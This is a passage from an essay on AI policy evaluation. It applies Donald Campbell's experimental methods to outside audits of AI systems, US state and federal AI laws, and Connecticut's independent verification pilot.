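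OpenAI's four assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to an oversight body and publish a shorter statement of the result and its limits. The public would not see the secret evidence, but someone other than the company and its evaluator could check it.

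### Advice and job offers

An evaluator that also sells advice has a reason to keep its client happy, and it may later have to judge its own recommendations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI. An evaluator could describe a fault and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it, but could not sell the repair. The rule would matter for large consulting firms such as Accenture, with which Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation in September 2026.

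Sherman and Strang point out that an evaluator that tells staff how to improve a programme becomes part of what it is evaluating. If an AI company fixes a model with its evaluator's help, it should therefore have someone else test the new version.

Jobs create a similar conflict. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, this rule would make audits harder to staff at first.

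### What the new rules require

In the United States, the current voluntary agreement and the main state laws would still let developers choose their own evaluators, whereas the Gujarat trial did not let factories choose theirs.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers have an outside evaluation? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, signed in September 2026 | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 | The company |
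| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers must, every year from 2028 | Presumably the developer, since the law names no body to designate auditors |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | A developer that wants an evaluation; the state designates qualified IVOs |
| Pooled fund | Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues | Yes, where lawmakers judge the risk high enough | The fund's administrator |

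The accord will produce results first. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted the deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so they will be hiring auditors before anyone has settled part of what the auditors should check.

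Of the three measures in force, Illinois's has the strongest requirement. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, and they must assess catastrophic risks. But if developers can choose their auditors and replace them each year, an auditor that owns no shares in a developer will still want to keep that developer's business. California's SB 813 lets the state check the expertise, independence and methods of organisations that want to call themselves IVOs. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Neither California law gives a reluctant developer much reason to give evaluators access.

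Connecticut's law of May 2026 offers companies a reward instead. It set up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This should encourage companies to take part, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. It has not become law.

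### Competing evaluators and named companies

Campbell relied less on a single neutral judge than most of these proposals do. He wanted governments to collect several measures of a reform's benefits and side effects, and to let the opposition party add its own. Experts on research methods would testify for both sides, and both parties would audit the basic records, which would stay public. He considered this "competitive scrutiny" the main source of objectivity in science.

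Sherman and Strang's seven restorative justice trials in Britain show how an independent evaluator can help. The government appointed Joanna Shapland to that role. Sherman read a draft of her final report and objected that it counted how many offenders were convicted again, but not how often. Shapland added the second measure, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. Readers should be wary of this measure, because Sherman had an interest in the outcome and suggested it after seeing a draft. But Shapland considered both measures, so neither side's choice alone decided the result.

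AI evaluation has little of this competition. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, so they may never examine the same claim, and outsiders can't reanalyse evidence that a company has redacted. A company's competitors would be its most motivated critics, but they are also the people it most wants to keep its secrets from. A regulator could instead give the same confidential records to two evaluators with different views of the risks, and let each choose its own measures. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and AI company staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, and this arrangement might also help with that.

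Campbell's advice to evaluate policies rather than named administrators is harder to apply to AI systems. Several officials can run the same policy, so a researcher can judge the policy without judging any of them. Only Anthropic develops Claude, so a bad result for Claude is also a bad result for Anthropic. Customers and regulators also need to know which company's model failed.

The current proposals disagree about how far an audit should go beyond the model. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular system in a particular use, and never to a developer or brand. This is close to Campbell's position. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it. They are right that a test of a released model would miss this danger.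 But a wider audit threatens more of the company's managers, so on Campbell's argument it will meet more resistance.

A company can resist an audit without falsifying anything, by narrowing the questions, redacting the answers or declining to invite the evaluator back. An audit of a named company therefore needs compulsory access more than a study of an anonymous programme does. Auditors could still keep part of Campbell's protection for individuals by naming the company but not the engineers they interview. The engineers will have less reason to hide a problem if they can't lose their jobs because of the report.

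## How to test an AI policy by experiment

Legislators, regulators and campaigners can become trapped too, once they have promised that a rule will work or warned that it will do harm. A senator who has said that compulsory audits will make AI safe would rather not learn that they make no difference, nor would an opponent who has said that audits will ruin the industry want to learn that they cost very little. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, publicly applauded Connecticut's legislature for passing its pilot, so a finding that verification doesn't reduce harm would be awkward for the group.

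Campbell's remedy was to try Policy A with Policy B in reserve. A government that wants to do this has to settle four things before the rule takes effect. Suppose that AI systems at a state's benefit agencies sometimes turn down people who qualify. First, the government should state the problem and its fallback. For example, it will audit the systems, and if wrongful denials haven't fallen by an agreed amount after two years, it will require a person to review every denial instead. Second, it should decide how to measure success and who will collect the data. Third, it should choose a design, which mostly means deciding who will go without the audits for a while, for comparison. Finally, it should promise that the result, good or bad, will be published on a set date by someone other than the officials who run the audits.

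Simulation may help a government choose its Policy A and Policy B. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite short stories about AI harms as if various policies were in force, and then to score how much less severe and widespread the harm seemed. They had 31 possible measures against political manipulation alone, which make more than 2 billion combinations, too many to try in practice. But the scores estimate how much harm ordinary people would think a policy prevents, which may differ from how much it does prevent. A government could therefore use the method to shortlist policies, but would still need a trial to test them.

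### What to measure

A reform can change how a problem is recorded as well as the problem itself. When Orlando Wilson reorganised Chicago's police, the number of reported petty thefts rose sharply because he had also reformed the record-keeping. The number of murders, which are harder to leave unrecorded, changed little. Similarly, if auditors of an AI system taught agencies to log complaints properly, recorded wrongful denials might rise while real ones fell. To guard against this, an outside team could recheck a random sample of cases from every agency without knowing which agencies had been audited.

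Catastrophes are harder to measure because they are rare. If each of six developers had a 1% chance of causing one in any year, there would be a 74% chance of no catastrophe in five years, with or without a new rule. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights and exploded on its tenth launch. A shuttle with a one-in-four chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine flights about 8% of the time.

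Evaluators can measure the steps by which a rule is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. They might plant faults in a test system and count how many the auditors find, or record how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards. They would still have to argue that catching those faults makes a catastrophe less likely. Campbell warned that officials tend to aim at the indicator and forget the problem it is meant to measure. Companies could likewise become good at finding planted faults and little else.

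### Drawing lots

The strongest of Campbell's designs is a true experiment, in which chance decides who gets the policy first. He thought a lottery was the most democratic way to share anything scarce. In the American trials of the Salk polio vaccine, some children received an injection of salt water, which would have been unthinkable if there had been enough vaccine for everyone. Most children had to go without the vaccine that year anyway, so the lottery did not leave them worse off, and it let researchers find out whether the vaccine worked. Qualified AI auditors are also scarce, so a lottery could decide who is audited first.

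Suppose that 120 agencies use AI for benefit decisions and the state has enough auditors for 60 of them in the first year. It chooses the 60 by lot and makes the others wait. In the audited agencies, wrongful denials fall from 20 to 14 per 1,000 applications, so an official who compared only before and after could announce that the audits had prevented 6 per 1,000. But in the waiting agencies wrongful denials also fall, from 20 to 17, perhaps because the software has improved. The audits therefore account for only about 3 of the 6.

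Part of that 3 may be luck. If the changes at individual agencies have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 6 × √(1/60 + 1/60), or about 1.1. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 1 to 5. The audits very probably helped, but they could have prevented anywhere from about one to five wrongful denials per 1,000 applications.

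Suppose that a rule binds only six companies, and the government chooses three by lottery to be audited while the other three wait. With the same standard deviation, the standard error rises to 4.9 and the interval widens to about plus or minus 14, which would hide almost any realistic effect. Even if every audited company improved more than every waiting one, a useless rule would produce that result one time in 20, because there are only 20 ways to choose the three audited companies. Lotteries between companies therefore don't work for rules that bind only a few frontier developers.

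A lottery among users sometimes solves the problem of having too few companies to compare. If a rule would make chatbots display a warning, a single company could show it to a random half of its users and have millions of people to compare. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, point out that large online platforms already run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish them, while outsiders have no reliable way to run their own. They want a scientific body to approve outside experiments, and they think the same argument applies to generative AI. Only forcing companies to publish their results might discourage them from studying their effects on society. In the United States, forcing a platform to change what it shows people might also violate the First Amendment. A lottery among users wouldn't work for a rule about how a company protects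 its models from theft, because the rule affects all its users at once. The government would again have only six companies to compare.

Politicians can still have a say in where a pilot project runs. Campbell suggested letting the usual lobbying decide which areas are eligible, then matching them in pairs and holding a public lottery to choose one from each pair. The government would have to keep equally good records on the areas that lose, which is rare in pilot projects.

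### Staged introduction and sharp cutoffs

A government that means to cover everyone can still run an experiment during the changeover by applying the rule to groups in random order and comparing the first group with the last. AI laws already start in stages, but usually not in a way that allows this comparison. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI consumer transparency and minor user protection regulation*, Connecticut's 2026 act imposed duties on subscription-based AI providers in October 2026 and will impose duties to protect minors in January 2028. Every company that a provision covers must comply on the same day, so there is no later group to compare with. If the state had randomly chosen some companies to start six months early, it could have learned about the effects that appear within six months, but not about later ones.

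When officials insist on giving a policy to those who need it most, they can still test it with what Campbell called a regression discontinuity design. The state might audit every agency that handled more than 50,000 applications last year and none below that line. Large and small agencies differ in many ways, but one with 51,000 applications should be much like one with 49,000. Evaluators plot wrongful denials against agency size, fit a line on each side of the cutoff, and look for a jump between the lines at the cutoff. The jump is the estimated effect of the audits on agencies near the cutoff, and the effect on the largest agencies may be different.

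Officials must apply the cutoff strictly. Campbell remarked that the scores behind it could even rest on "nepotism, whimsey, and superstition", as long as officials followed them exactly. If they make exceptions for agencies that seem promising, those agencies may do better even without audits, and the evaluator will mistake this for an effect of the audits. AI laws often use a threshold of computing power or cost to decide which developers they cover, but few developers will be close to it, and those that are may deliberately stay just below. A cutoff based on last year's applications prevents such avoidance, because agencies can't change them afterwards.

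### Comparing states

If nobody can control who gets the policy, evaluators can still compare places that have it with similar places that don't, over several years before and after it starts. Campbell could study Connecticut's speeding crackdown this way only because neighbouring states had not introduced one too. He noted that differences in state law had also helped other researchers study compulsory arbitration of strikes and the effect of price on liquor sales.

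State AI laws offer similar opportunities. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* reports that Connecticut, Colorado and California all regulate the use of AI in employment decisions. A researcher could compare hiring in those states with hiring in states that have no such law. If Congress overrode the state laws and imposed one rule everywhere on the same day, researchers could no longer make this comparison.

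That is a drawback of federal override, but not a decisive one. Campbell called the existing variety of state laws "wasteful and unjust", and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want states to harmonise their rules to reduce the burden on developers. Campbell advised central governments to vary their own policies on purpose. Congress could introduce a national rule state by state in random order, which would provide better evidence than the present accidental differences. Alternatively, it could set a minimum and let states go further. The argument for keeping state differences is also weaker for frontier developers than for employers and public agencies, because a developer that sells one model nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, making its AI the same in every state despite the different laws.

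### A single series, and AI that keeps changing

If a rule has to start everywhere at once, evaluators can compare its results only with the record of earlier years. They could judge a national ban on unlabelled AI voices in phone calls by comparing monthly reports of phone fraud from before and after it began. This is the weakest of Campbell's designs, and he thought it could detect only abrupt and decisive changes, because evaluators can't distinguish a gradual reform from everything else that is gradually changing.

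Rapid change in AI is a much bigger problem for a single series than for a lottery. In a single series, a new model released in the same month as the ban could raise or lower fraud by itself. In a lottery, if better software arrives halfway through the audit trial, both groups of agencies can get it, and the difference between them still measures the effect of the audits. The result may not apply to the next generation of software, however, so the state should repeat the trial. Campbell recommended evaluating a reform each time a new place adopted it, even after it had become standard practice.

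People also adapt to rules. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes how, in 2012, Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The people promoting it changed their behaviour and became more popular. A trial that ended after the first few weeks might have missed this.

### Acting before the results are in

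A demand for evidence can be a way to delay. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with recent arguments against regulating AI. They also found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose.

They answer this by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers do their work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. These rules produce evidence, so a lack of it is a reason to adopt them soon.

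This argument is persuasive for registration and incident reports, because all of Campbell's designs except the lottery need records from before the policy began. It is less persuasive for outside risk assessments, which cost more than filling in a form and could give false reassurance if they don't work. Process rules need testing too.

An experiment need not delay a policy. In the audit example, half the agencies are audited immediately, and the rest wait only because there are too few auditors. Where one failure would be intolerable, a government should apply the rule to everyone and accept a weaker study design. Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that AI policy must wait for randomised trials, and they accept historical cases and simulations as evidence. People who say there is too little evidence for a rule, but also oppose collecting more through incident reporting, probably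 want delay.

### Experiments so far

J. Nathan Matias has applied Campbell's ideas to online communities. His 2017 dissertation, *Governing Human and Machine Behavior in an Experimenting Society*, introduced CivilServant, software that lets communities on the discussion site Reddit test their own policies. In one experiment, reported in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (2019), Matias worked with the moderators of a science forum with 13 million subscribers. For about a month in 2016, they randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would open with a message listing the kinds of comment moderators would remove. The message raised newcomers' compliance with the rules by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average.

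The experiment tested the announcement of the rules, not the rules themselves. It was also an easy case, because the message took almost no effort and the moderators could drop it at any time, so they had little to fear from a bad result. But it shows that people who run a policy will sometimes agree to test it. *CivilServant* (Matias and Mou, 2018) found that moderators used the results of such experiments to change their practices, and that other communities and platforms repeated the experiments.

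Researchers have begun to set standards for randomised trials of AI itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines, based partly on a framework that Campbell helped to develop. They cover trials that randomly assign access to an AI system and don't deal directly with rules, but much of the advice also applies to trials of policies. Researchers should fix or record the version of the model, check whether the comparison group is secretly using AI, and choose groups that don't affect one another.

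The last point could be a problem for the audit example. If many agencies buy software from the same supplier, an audit at one may lead the supplier to fix the software for all of them. The waiting agencies would then improve as well, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. The state could draw lots among suppliers instead, but if there were only eight, it would have almost the same problem as with six frontier developers. The guidelines also set a stricter threshold than usual for new claims, a *p*-value of 0.005, which the audit result, at about 0.007, would narrowly miss.

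Randomised trials of actual AI rules are hard to find, but there are quasi-experiments. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023, citing privacy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. In the first two business days after the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software. After that, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

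The evidence for that 50% is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested four measures of activity in two groups of programmers, and only one of the eight results for those days was statistically significant. If a ban had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Software releases were the researchers' preferred measure, which makes luck a less likely explanation. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. It also warned that some Italians had probably got round the ban, which would make the measured effect too small.

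Kreitmeir and Raschky measured programmers' output. They also looked at national figures on Google searches and use of the anonymity software Tor to see whether Italians in general were turning to tools for evading the ban. They did not measure privacy, so their study can estimate the ban's effect on programmers' output but can't show whether the ban achieved its purpose.

### Connecticut's IVO pilot

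Connecticut now has a chance to do better. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the IVO pilot will run from July 2027 to June 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection will administer the pilot and must also evaluate it by the end of 2028, using criteria and methods that an institute at the University of Connecticut will develop. The act neither requires nor rules out a comparison group.

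Without one, the results will be hard to interpret. Companies will choose whether to take part, and the careful ones may be keener to do so. Verified systems would then cause less harm even if verification achieved nothing. Each IVO will also propose its own measures and targets, so the state could end up with five definitions of success. The evaluation is due only 18 months after the pilot starts, and the department will spend part of that time approving IVOs.

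The institute could fix much of this before July 2027. It could choose one measure of harm for every IVO to report alongside its own. If more companies apply than the IVOs can handle, the department could ask the IVOs to choose by lottery which companies go first, and ask those that wait to report the same figures. A lottery would suit small firms that use AI in hiring or lending better than frontier developers, because there are many more such firms.
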